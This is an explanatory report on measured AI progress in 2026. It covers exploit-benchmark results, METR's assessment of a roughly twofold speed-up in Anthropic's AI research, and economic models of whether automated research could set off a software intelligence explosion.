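Opus 5 and Mythos 5 have almost the same index score for general ability, but Mythos 5 is much better at one dangerous skill, exploiting software flaws. In one test, Anthropic gave models a set of flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla had already fixed. Mythos 5 produced a full working exploit in 88 percent of attempts, Opus 5 in 52 percent and Opus 4.8 in 9 percent.

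All-or-nothing scoring can also turn a moderate improvement into a dramatic one. ExploitBench, another security test, awards up to 16 marks for progress towards a complete exploit. Mythos 5 averaged 10.8 marks, about twice Opus 4.8's 5.6, but it completed 132 exploits while Opus 4.8 completed two.

Scott Alexander used this kind of arithmetic to argue that Mythos Preview's hacking ability mostly reflected continuous progress, since scores on one standard set of security challenges had risen from 17 to 100 percent over eighteen months. Mowshowitz agreed but replied that tasks with a threshold are sometimes the ones that matter. A bank, for example, cares whether an attacker can get in, because an attack that gets halfway does little harm.

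The effects of Mythos Preview were sudden. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June. The model's ability was only one cause, since about 50 organisations had received access on the same day and had a great deal of free computing to use.

Epoch AI suspects that the model's main advantage in finding flaws was that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws were serious. A maintainer with time to check 20 reports a week would confirm two flaws a week if one report in ten were real, and 18 if nine in ten were. A model could therefore lead to nine times as many repairs without finding more flaws than its predecessor.

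## Anthropic in 2026: measuring whether AI is speeding up AI research

By the summer of 2026, the public evidence suggested that Claude Mythos Preview had lifted Anthropic's trend line once without making it steeper. METR reached a different conclusion in November, after seeing scores for models that Anthropic had not released. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because of AI.

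METR's staff worked on the assessment for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts their effort at about two and a half full-time workers. The staff held around fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models. METR did not ask for or receive access to Anthropic's unreleased models.

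### Twice the old pace, with a wide margin

METR's main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the capabilities index. It compares how fast Claude models' scores have risen since October 2025 with how fast they rose between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Estimate | Pace compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Main analysis, Claude models only | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
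| Other ways of analysing the same benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement for Anthropic | about 2 times |

Anthropic progressed at an estimated 1.9 times the old pace. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3, and the team was not unanimous.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the interval in the first row covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, which leaves out a good deal of the total uncertainty. The second row comes largely from changing an assumption about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed. An index has no natural unit, so researchers have to decide how much harder one hard task is than another. The newest models appear to have improved a lot if researchers place the hardest tasks far apart on the scale, but the same results look like ordinary progress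 if those tasks are close together. METR found that most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

METR suggests two possible reasons why the figure is lower across all developers. Anthropic's earlier figures may be too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Anthropic also progressed relatively slowly during the comparison period before late 2025, whereas Epoch AI found that progress across the industry had already sped up around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024.

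The unreleased models are the best evidence that the change is more than one jump. METR dated each one to when most Anthropic employees could use it. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the scores no longer fit a single step up at Mythos Preview once these models are included. Including the unreleased models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

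All of these figures are for well-specified tasks whose answers a program or a marker can grade. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check. The benchmarks are also running out of difficult questions. Two weeks after the Anthropic assessment, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities most relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure even in public models.

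### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The removed material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, forecasts for future models, some intermediate measures of performance and details of possible bottlenecks. METR could tell readers which of its conclusions depended on this evidence, but not what the evidence was.

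Anthropic's reason for the redactions was that the details could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Partway through METR's work, Anthropic withdrew a planned check on how it divided its compute between safety work and making models more capable.

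An earlier Anthropic risk report, published in August, also differed between its public and private versions. The public version described a substantial speed-up from AI that fell short of a doubling. In the private version, according to Brinsa, the central estimate was just below a twofold speed-up. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97 times.

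The factor of two matters because it is the early-warning threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. The company crosses it when it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but says those models had plausibly already crossed the threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its share sale that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

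### Why faster staff don't mean equally faster progress

In April 2026, Anthropic reported that staff who used Mythos Preview estimated, on average, that it made them about four times as productive. But the company estimated that the model sped up overall progress by well under a factor of two. Staff still had to test their ideas on limited compute, and the model helped more with engineering work than with deciding what to try.

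An experiment might take two days to program and two days to run. If AI makes the programming 12 times faster, the whole experiment takes two days and four hours instead of four days, which is less than twice as fast. *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* (Linch, 2026) similarly argues that if the physicists at Los Alamos had thought twice as fast, they would not have built the atomic bomb in half the time, because they would have spent longer waiting for uranium and plutonium. AI researchers can use the time they save to prepare more experiments, but they need chips to run them. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried far more of them.

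Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research uses a simple formula to convert one kind of speed-up into the other:

$$\text{speed of software progress} \;\propto\; L^{0.55}\,K^{0.45}$$

*L* is the amount of research work, by people or AI, and *K* is the compute available for experiments. With the same compute, four times the work gives

$$4^{0.55} \approx 2.1$$

This is higher than Anthropic's own estimate. If its staff really had become four times as productive, the company should have been just past a doubling in April.

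Greenblatt considered a fourfold productivity gain very unlikely. According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a gain that large would mean Anthropic would be equally happy to give up all AI assistance if its technical staff could instead work four times as fast, at meetings and thinking as well as coding.

In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR had already criticised the company's use of staff surveys. It objected to the sample size, the framing of the questions and the coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing reply as a negative one. People are also poor judges of how much AI speeds up their work. In a METR trial in early 2025, software developers believed AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had made them about 20 percent slower. The tools have improved a great deal since,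 but that is no reason to think people have become better at estimating how much they help.

Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher giving a personal view, based his estimate on code output rather than opinions. Anthropic had reported that each contributor was adding eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helped only with coding. If coding and other work matter equally, a researcher's total output is multiplied by the square root of eight, or about 2.8.

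The overall gain is close to 2.8 whether extra code is a good or a poor substitute for other work, such as thinking. If it is a poor substitute, researchers will have spent less time coding, so the eightfold output means that AI made coding more than eight times faster and freed many hours for other work. If it is a good substitute, they will have spent more time coding, so the gain per hour must be less than eightfold.

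A more serious problem is that AI writes longer code. Developers in the early-2025 trial wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use it. If 1.8 is about right for Anthropic, an eightfold increase in lines is a 4.4-fold increase in code after adjusting for the extra length, and the gain per researcher falls to about 2.1. Some of the new code is also barely useful and was written only because writing code has become so easy. Kwa settled on about 2.5. By Greenblatt's formula, that makes software progress about 1.7 times as fast, which is compatible with what Anthropic said in April.

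Since then, staff have reported still larger gains.

| When | Gain that staff reported | Software progress by Greenblatt's formula, with the same compute |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025, heavy users | 2 times (median) | 1.5 times |
| April 2026 | about 4 times | 2.1 times |
| October 2026 | about 12 times | 3.9 times |

The rows come from different kinds of survey, so they don't form a proper trend. METR's Hjalmar Wijk, whom the LessWrong user wunan quotes, suspected that even the first figure was inflated. The last figure comes from informal Slack polls in which staff voted with emoji, and METR treated it as very loose evidence.

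Even so, a twelvefold gain for staff could be consistent with a doubling of overall progress. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates how much faster software would have to advance to produce that doubling. AI progress comes from better software and from larger training runs, and faster researchers speed up only the first. If each used to supply half the progress, software has to advance three times as fast to double the total. If software supplied two thirds, the figure is 2.5. Allowing for other uncertainties, Cotra uses a range of two to three. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted material.

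Cotra then assumes that research work and compute matter equally in finding better software. On that assumption, researchers would have to be four to nine times as productive to make software advance two to three times as fast. The faster pace also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so by now they would have to be perhaps ten times as productive.

Ten is close to the twelve that staff reported, and Cotra finds the agreement surprisingly good. I wouldn't put much weight on it, because reasonable changes to the assumptions could put the answer anywhere from about four to well over ten, and the poll could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three.

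### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current speed-up, but it attributes more of the initial rise in late 2025 to other causes. Anthropic's staff disagreed on the split, and one said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. That would rule out the simplest alternative explanation, that Anthropic was just training bigger models than its old trend would predict. But METR's detailed reasons are redacted, so outsiders can't test the 80 percent figure.

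Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points instead to the compute that a company uses for experiments. If AI lets researchers prepare twice as many experiments, the company has a strong incentive to find the chips to run them. Suppose research work and experiment compute both grow by a factor *k*. Greenblatt's formula then gives

$$k^{0.55}\times k^{0.45} = k$$

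Measured by the exponents, the extra work accounts for 55 percent of the gain and the extra compute for the other 45 percent. If the two together produced 80 percent of Anthropic's speed-up, AI's own share of the speed-up would be 55 percent of that 80 percent, or 44 percent.

The calculation also weakens Cotra's. To double the speed of software progress, researchers must be about 3.5 times as productive if compute follows its previous trend, but only twice as productive if the company also doubles its experiment compute. The productivity of Anthropic's staff may therefore have risen much less than tenfold.

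Tadepalli uses Anthropic's incentives to infer how much compute it should have given its researchers, rather than relying on a published record of how much it gave them. If Anthropic had to take chips away from paying customers, it may have added fewer than the formula suggests, and AI's share would be larger.

The share also depends on what "due to AI" means. If Anthropic bought the extra chips only because AI had made more experiments worth running, then neither part of the gain would have happened without AI, and METR's 80 percent could be right. Tadepalli's smaller share is the relevant one for predicting what AI could do with a fixed stock of chips.

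The difference is large enough to change forecasts. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate from METR's figures that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. That put Anthropic five months ahead of *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress that the same group published in 2025. With AI's share at 44 percent instead of 80, a similar calculation gives a factor of about 1.4.

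### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind measured

In *Research acceleration*, published in November 2026, OpenAI estimated how often its AI agents completed research tasks unaided. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated success rate rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. Success varied by type of work, from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users. The median researcher was using $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices.

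Doubling an agent's success rate could save much more than twice as much time. Suppose each task would take a person three hours, and checking the agent's work takes half an hour whether or not it succeeded. At a 23 percent success rate, the agent saves an average of 0.69 hours per task before the half hour of checking, for a net gain of about 11 minutes. At 46 percent, the net gain is about 53 minutes. But the success rate also depends on which tasks researchers hand over. If they learned to pick the ones that agents do well, the rate would rise without any improvement in the agents. If they handed over more ambitious tasks, the rate would rise less than it would have on the original tasks.

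None of this shows how fast OpenAI's models are improving. Even if an agent could finish every three-hour task, researchers might still have to wait for chips. A writer on Redwood Research's blog expected AI to be speeding up work more at Anthropic than at OpenAI, because Anthropic's best internal models gave engineers more help. One reader objected that OpenAI's public models seemed better at difficult engineering.

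Google DeepMind's measurement is closer to Anthropic's. Decrypt reported in October 2026 (*Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*) that the company had found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. AI was writing most of its production code, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Its internal capabilities index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

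Within weeks Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, gave a different account. He called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the recent gains, in an interview that The News International covered in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*. Both accounts could be true if AI helped teams finish models sooner while the index kept rising at its usual rate, or if the effect began too recently to show in the October data. They could also conflict, and an executive's remark in an interview is much weaker evidence than a measured trend.

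The three companies' results therefore conflict less than they seem to. OpenAI counts finished tasks, while Anthropic and Google DeepMind track the abilities of the resulting models. Those two also use different private indices, so a steady line at one and a steeper line at the other may partly reflect their choice of tests. The companies may also have sped up by different amounts. METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers is roughly what we would expect if Anthropic had sped up sharply and some of its competitors had not.

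### A faster pace or a continuing acceleration

A doubling over the past year is compatible with very different futures. The table shows three simple possibilities, with progress counted in years at the old pace.

| | First year | Second year | Third year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One jump, then the old pace | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| A lasting doubling of the pace | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| A pace that doubles every year | 2 | 4 | 8 |

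The three companies would be level at the end of the first year. After three years, the first would have made four years of progress, the second six and the third 14. METR thinks the unreleased models make a single jump less likely, but one year of scores isn't enough to distinguish a lasting doubling from a pace that keeps rising.

Even to keep progress at twice its old speed, AI's help has to keep growing. As Cotra explains, each improvement takes more work to find than the last. Before AI helped much, companies kept up by hiring more people and buying more chips. When progress doubles in speed, the work gets harder twice as fast, but the number of people still grows at roughly its old rate. If AI's help stayed at today's level, progress would gradually slow down again.

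According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. It also reported that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though researchers saw "signs of life". Choosing good experiments may now be less of an obstacle, since Claude Opus 5.5 had beaten human experts at this on the small tasks in TasteVal.

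Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates two conclusions people drew from the assessment. The first is that AI will soon be able to do all of AI research. The second is that progress will then keep accelerating by itself, which depends on whether each improvement leads to a large enough further one. Davidson became much more confident of the first conclusion and only moderately more confident of the second.

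The feedback depends on three links: better models must do more research work, that work must produce more research despite limited compute, and that research must produce better models. Davidson thinks the assessment is strong evidence for the first link and slight evidence for the third. On the second, Davidson argues that a doubling without faster growth in compute rules out the strictest view, that a chip shortage would have cancelled the gain from faster researchers almost immediately. A shortage could still slow progress later.

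If Tadepalli is right, the second link has not been tested much yet. Anthropic may have avoided a compute shortage by giving its researchers more compute, which a company with a fixed stock of chips could not do.

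## The proposed software intelligence explosion: when faster experiments would feed on themselves

Anthropic's models were improving faster in 2026, but the company was also still adding chips. In a software intelligence explosion, each improved system would have to find the next improvement sooner without extra chips. Whether this loop speeds up or slows to a stop depends on a few quantities that economists have tried to measure.

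### When the loop speeds up

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a 2025 report from the research group Forethought, explains the loop with a toy model. An AI researcher writes one paper a month, and after two papers the software is efficient enough to run two such researchers on the same chips. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months. Progress slows because the work needed for each doubling triples while the workforce only doubles.

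If each doubling needs only one and a half times as many papers as the one before, the doublings take two months, then one and a half, then just over one. In the model, the software becomes infinitely efficient after eight months.

Economists write the general version as

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta\,R^{\lambda}A^{1-\beta}$$

where *A* is the level of the software, *R* is research effort and δ is a constant. The exponent λ describes how well extra effort adds up. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers only double the pace, because they get in each other's way or duplicate work. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find, as it did for the speedrun.

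Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many researchers, so *R* is proportional to *A*, and the growth rate of *A* is proportional to $A^{\lambda-\beta}$. It rises only if λ is greater than β. The usual way to put this is that the returns to research,

$$r = \frac{\lambda}{\beta}$$

must exceed 1. Each doubling then takes $2^{\beta-\lambda}$ times as long as the last. If λ is 1, that is about 79 percent as long at *r* = 1.5 and about 135 percent as long at *r* = 0.7. The table assumes that the first doubling takes 30 days.

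| | *r* = 0.7 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second doubling | 40 days | 30 days | 24 days |
| Fifth doubling | 98 days | 30 days | 12 days |
| Tenth doubling | 435 days | 30 days | 4 days |
| First five doublings together | 296 days | 150 days | 100 days |

Even at *r* = 0.7, the software improves 32-fold in ten months, so a loop that is slowing down could still produce remarkable progress within a year. At *r* = 1.5, the formula predicts infinite progress in about five months, which can't happen. As software approaches the best that the chips can run, *r* must fall below 1 and eventually to zero.

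### Estimating r from past research

Researchers estimate *r* from past data because nobody can observe it in a fully automated laboratory. If software efficiency doubled every year while the number of researchers doubled every 18 months, *r* was about 1.5.

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill did this for three areas of AI in 2025, measuring effort by the number of people publishing papers. Their central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, with wide ranges around them. Chan and colleagues rely mainly on these central estimates. The table adds an estimate for computer chess by Ege Erdil and colleagues, which Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, lists beside Ho and Whitfill's.

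| Field | Central estimate of *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |

Language models are the most relevant field, and their entire estimated range is above 1. But the range doesn't account for several possible errors. Language models have borrowed ideas from computer vision and other fields, so counting only language researchers misses some of the effort. The estimates also measure how efficiently developers can train a model, whereas the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on how efficiently it can run each one.

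The most serious problem is that compute was growing throughout the period. Some of the progress that these estimates attribute to researchers may have come from the larger experiments they could run, or from methods such as the transformer that help mainly at large scale. If so, *r* would be lower with a fixed stock of chips. Chan and colleagues also give reasons *r* could be higher. Most estimates ignore improvements made after pre-training, and a very capable researcher may achieve more than any number of mediocre ones.

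Correcting for all this involves a lot of judgement. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, starts from an estimate of 1.4 for computer vision. It doubles this to 2.8 because better training also makes models more capable, and raises it to 4 for improvements after pre-training. It then lowers the figure to 3 because compute for experiments would stop growing, to 1.7 because researchers would no longer have new scales of hardware to exploit, and to 1.2 because the easiest ideas will already have been found by 2030.

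Their first step multiplies by 2, a compromise between 1.7 from small machine-learning experiments and 2.5 from studies of human productivity. If they had used 1.7 and kept the other steps the same, their result would have been about 1.0, the boundary between an intelligence explosion and progress that slows down.

### Whether a shortage of compute would stop it

In all these calculations, extra thinking can make up for a lack of extra experiments. Sceptics reply that AI research is empirical. They accept that researchers can plan their experiments better, but argue that once the waste is gone, more thinking won't help much, and each new idea will take more experiments to find than the last.

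A standard formula from economics makes the objection precise:

$$Y = \left(\tfrac12 K^{\rho} + \tfrac12 L^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

*K* is the compute for experiments, *L* is the amount of thinking, and *Y* is the research they produce together. All three equal 1 today. The number ρ determines how easily one input can replace the other, and economists usually convert it into the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). If ρ is negative, then $L^{\rho}$ shrinks towards zero as *L* grows. With *K* fixed at 1, output can never exceed

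$$\left(\tfrac12\right)^{1/\rho} = 2^{-1/\rho}$$

| ρ | σ | Output with 1,000 times the thinking | Output with unlimited thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 3.8 | 4 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 4.9 | 6 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 32 | no limit |

One well-known study of American manufacturing estimated σ at about 0.7. If AI research were similar, an unlimited supply of brilliant AI researchers would make it only about six times as productive. Progress would then slow, because ideas would keep getting harder to find while research output stayed at its ceiling.

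Davidson answers this objection in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). The studies behind such estimates cover cases where the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, but an intelligence explosion would multiply the amount of thinking by thousands or millions. The studies also measure the effect of hiring more workers, not smarter or faster ones. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that a company would progress six times as fast if all its researchers were as good as its best one. These are good reasons to distrust the factory figures, but they don't establish the right figure.

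Davidson also argues that bottlenecks weaken when people have time to reorganise their work. A factory with twice as many workers and the same machines may gain little next year, but over decades its owners can redesign production around the extra labour. Fast-thinking AI systems doing the research might reorganise a laboratory in days or weeks. They could stop failing experiments early, find bugs before using any chips, and choose research that needs little compute. Progress would be possible if even one of these methods worked well.

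Another reply is that a research team needs experiments rather than compute as such. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. A sceptic can say that only experiments close in size to the largest models matter, and that more efficient software wouldn't increase their number. Davidson points out that over the past decade, the largest training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI chips. The world could therefore run fewer and fewer of these large experiments, yet algorithms kept improving.

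This is good evidence that researchers don't need a fixed number of experiments at full scale. It is weaker evidence about what researchers could do with a fixed stock of chips, since total compute and the number of researchers both rose fast during that decade.

Davidson concludes that ρ is probably between −0.2 and 0, and that a shortage of compute would therefore make little difference early on. The table above suggests a bigger effect, since a thousand times as much thinking makes research 32 times as productive if ρ is 0 but only 10 times as productive if ρ is −0.2. Davidson is also unsure, giving a 10 to 40 percent chance that software alone will produce the equivalent of a 100,000-fold increase in training compute within a year.

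### What companies' spending suggests about σ

AI companies' own choices offer more direct evidence than factories do. When wages rise relative to the price of compute, a company that can easily replace people with compute will buy much more of it. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tested this with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They fitted

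$$\ln\frac{K}{H} = \sigma \ln\frac{w}{p} + \text{constant}$$

where *K* is research compute, *H* is the number of staff, *w* is the wage and *p* is the price of compute.

The estimated elasticity of substitution between compute and labor, σ, was 2.58. When wages doubled relative to the price of compute, companies used about six times as much compute per employee. This suggests that compute and labor can easily replace each other, so a shortage of chips wouldn't prevent an intelligence explosion.

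Their other model counts the near-frontier experiments a company can afford instead of its total compute. It estimates σ at −0.10. In theory σ can't be negative, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra thinking would achieve nothing without more experiments. The two models give different results because a single calculation became much cheaper over the decade, while an experiment near the size of the largest models became much more expensive.

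Whitfill and Wu show that for any σ below 1, an explosion requires ideas to get easier to find as software improves, which they consider fairly implausible. If σ is exactly 1, *r* multiplied by the weight of thinking in research must exceed 1. Ryan Greenblatt's formula for Anthropic gives thinking a weight of 0.55, so *r* would have to be above 1.8. Ho and Whitfill's central estimate of *r* is just above that for language models and below it for computer vision.

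Neither value of σ deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations and often had to estimate wages from job advertisements and similar sources. They also had no measurements of research compute over time, so they took a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company in every year. As they acknowledge, this amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, even though that number is the main input to their second model. In the first model, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, below the threshold of 1, when they calculated the price of compute differently.

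### Tasks that AI can't yet do

Even with plenty of compute, a few tasks that only people can do could hold back everything else. If people must do a tenth of the work and nothing can replace it, AI can make research at most ten times faster. Tadepalli builds this problem into the loop. If α is the share of research tasks that AI can do and *H* is the amount of human work, then unlimited AI labour could raise research output to at most

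$$\frac{H}{(1-\alpha)^{1/(1-\sigma)}}$$

Here σ describes how easily more work on one task makes up for less work on another. If σ is zero and α is 90 percent, the ceiling is ten times what people could do alone. If σ is instead 0.61, the value Tadepalli prefers, the ceiling is about 370 times.

The ceiling rises as AI learns to do more tasks, so an explosion requires AI both to take over the remaining human tasks quickly enough and to become cheaper to run quickly enough. If AI only learns new tasks, the company spreads the same number of AI workers over more jobs, and if it only gets cheaper, the remaining human tasks limit progress. Each kind of progress has its own version of *r*, and both must exceed 1.

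Tadepalli estimates how fast AI is taking over tasks by combining the growth in METR's time horizons with the lengths of METR's test tasks. On these figures, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the work people still do. After removing the part of the trend that comes from growing compute, Tadepalli gets a return of 3.45, well above 1. The estimate assumes that METR's tasks have roughly the same mix of lengths as the work inside an AI company, and nobody has published a full list of that work.

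For the cost of running AI, the return is only 1.07. Efficiency on fixed tasks has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, and the number of researchers about 2.4-fold.

Tadepalli then drew each input at random from a range meant to cover the published evidence, and repeated this 200,000 times. In 49 percent of the draws, both returns exceeded 1. Different but equally reasonable ranges would change that share, so it isn't the probability of an explosion. Efficiency was the weaker of the two returns in 80 percent of draws, which is a sturdier finding. None of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress produced an explosion, compared with 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest.

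The evidence on efficiency is very uncertain. One of Tadepalli's four sources is based on the falling price of running open models. Its estimate is a 3.2-fold improvement a year, which would give a return of about 1.4. Another counts only the improvements in Gundlach and colleagues' study whose benefit doesn't grow with scale. Those improvements total about 9 percent a year, which would give a return of about 0.1 and no chance of an explosion. That figure is probably too pessimistic, because a new method that works best at large scale would still help a company that already has many chips. But the company could no longer make its old methods more valuable just by scaling up.

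Tadepalli's model also leaves out compute for experiments, so its result shows what might happen if the compute objection fails but doesn't rebut that objection.

### Training time and data

A company that trains each new model for three months can produce only four successive generations a year, however clever its AI researchers are. To keep up with research that moves ten times as fast, it would have to cut the training time to about nine days.

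Forethought suggests that developers use some of the gain in training efficiency to shorten their runs. If training becomes 30 times as efficient, a company could make its runs three times shorter and use the remaining tenfold gain to build a better model. When Forethought included this trade-off in its later forecast, the results barely changed. In a typical case, the pace of progress doubled after every six doublings of software instead of every five. But the calculation assumes that developers can keep shortening their runs, and nobody knows how close a useful run could get to the minimum length that step-by-step training imposes. Developers can also improve an existing model through further training, which takes less time than starting again.

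Data might limit some abilities more than others. Chan and colleagues point out that people may struggle to provide useful examples to a system that already outperforms them. Since a program can check much of AI research, the loop could keep running while abilities that depend on slow physical tests lag behind. AI might become extraordinarily good at improving software but much less so at developing medicines.

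### How fast and how far

A software intelligence explosion would begin with a very large workforce of AI researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough chips to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. In one set of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens on work that would take a person up to a day. At that rate, 10 trillion tokens a day would equal the work of 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million allowing for a tenfold error either way.

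This assumes that expert-level AI will need no more computation to run than today's models and that OpenAI will use all of those chips for research, leaving none for customers. But the first AI systems to match human experts may need far more computation. Forethought warns that if AI needed thousands of seconds to do what an expert does in one second, ten million copies would do only as much as a few thousand people.

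Chan and colleagues also calculate how quickly progress could accelerate after full automation. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates, averaged over the three fields, give a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, so each doubling takes about 76 percent as long as the last. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, AI progress would be ten times as fast as today after about 17 months.

A λ of 1.40 is hard to believe, because it means doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace. With the same *r* but a λ of 0.6, the value Davidson and Houlden use, the tenfold acceleration takes about three years instead of 17 months. Software would have to improve about a millionfold in that time, compared with a few hundredfold in the original calculation, so it might reach its limits before the pace increases tenfold. On the other hand, Chan and colleagues' calculation starts from today's pace and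 leaves out any immediate gain from millions of new researchers.

Davidson and Houlden include that gain in Forethought's forecast. They imagine replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that each think 30 times as fast. They guess that this would initially make software progress about eight times as fast, with a range of two to 32 times. They estimate that software could improve between a millionfold and ten-quadrillionfold (10¹⁶) on the first fully automated system before reaching its limit, based partly on how much more efficiently people learn than AI does. They say this estimate involves a good deal of guesswork.

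On these assumptions, the researchers estimate about a 60 percent chance that software alone will compress more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20 percent chance that it will compress more than ten. They think compressing 30 years into one would require a fundamentally new approach to AI.

The 60 percent figure depends less on the feedback loop than it seems to. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has supplied half of recent AI progress. An eightfold increase in the pace of software progress would therefore produce four years of overall progress in one year, even if *r* were exactly 1 and nothing accelerated further. In their typical case, most of the speed-up comes from the huge workforce at the start. The loop has more effect on the chance of ten years' progress in one year.

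Their model also sets σ at 1, which Davidson, in a separate analysis of compute, says is probably a little too high. The model ignores improvements that weaker AI systems will already have found. When they modelled a gradual approach to full automation, the chance of ten years' progress in one year rose to 32 percent, but they also chose more favourable values for *r* and the limit.

### The case for taking it seriously, and a sceptic's view

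Chan and colleagues include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. They conclude that an explosion is consistent with the evidence. They think diminishing returns probably won't prevent one. They call the evidence on compute mixed, and say they have no direct evidence on whether training time would hold an explosion back.

Their case also rests on how quickly AI companies are automating their own work. At Anthropic, AI wrote over 80 percent of approved code by May 2026, up from a few percent in January 2025. Between March and August 2026, the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1 to 26 percent. If time horizons keep growing at their recent pace, by mid-2028 AI will be able to complete research projects that last several months. Chan and colleagues call this extrapolation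 tentative and note that GPT-6 still failed some debugging tasks that experienced researchers could complete.

Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* (2025) is more sceptical. It argues that AI is getting better at many tasks at once, rather than becoming vastly superhuman at a few that might set off an explosion. It expects that in a few years AI will reliably do tasks it had managed only 1 to 5 percent of the time, but will not transform whole fields, and that software will remain subject to largely the same constraints.

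The prediction of broad improvement has held up well, but the claim that AI would transform no field already looks doubtful for programming. At Anthropic, AI went from writing almost none of the code to writing most of it in about 16 months. The sceptic's point about constraints is harder to dismiss, because even an AI that writes perfect code has to wait for training runs to finish, and the automation figures don't measure how much research a company could do if it stopped adding chips.

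### Experiments that could narrow the range

Whitfill and Wu plan to measure σ with randomised trials. A trial could give similar research teams different amounts of compute and compare how much each improves the same model. For now, forecasters often have to rely on researchers' guesses. In interviews that Forethought cites, AI researchers thought they would progress 40 percent more slowly with a tenth of the compute. Greenblatt's formula implies they would be about 65 percent slower.

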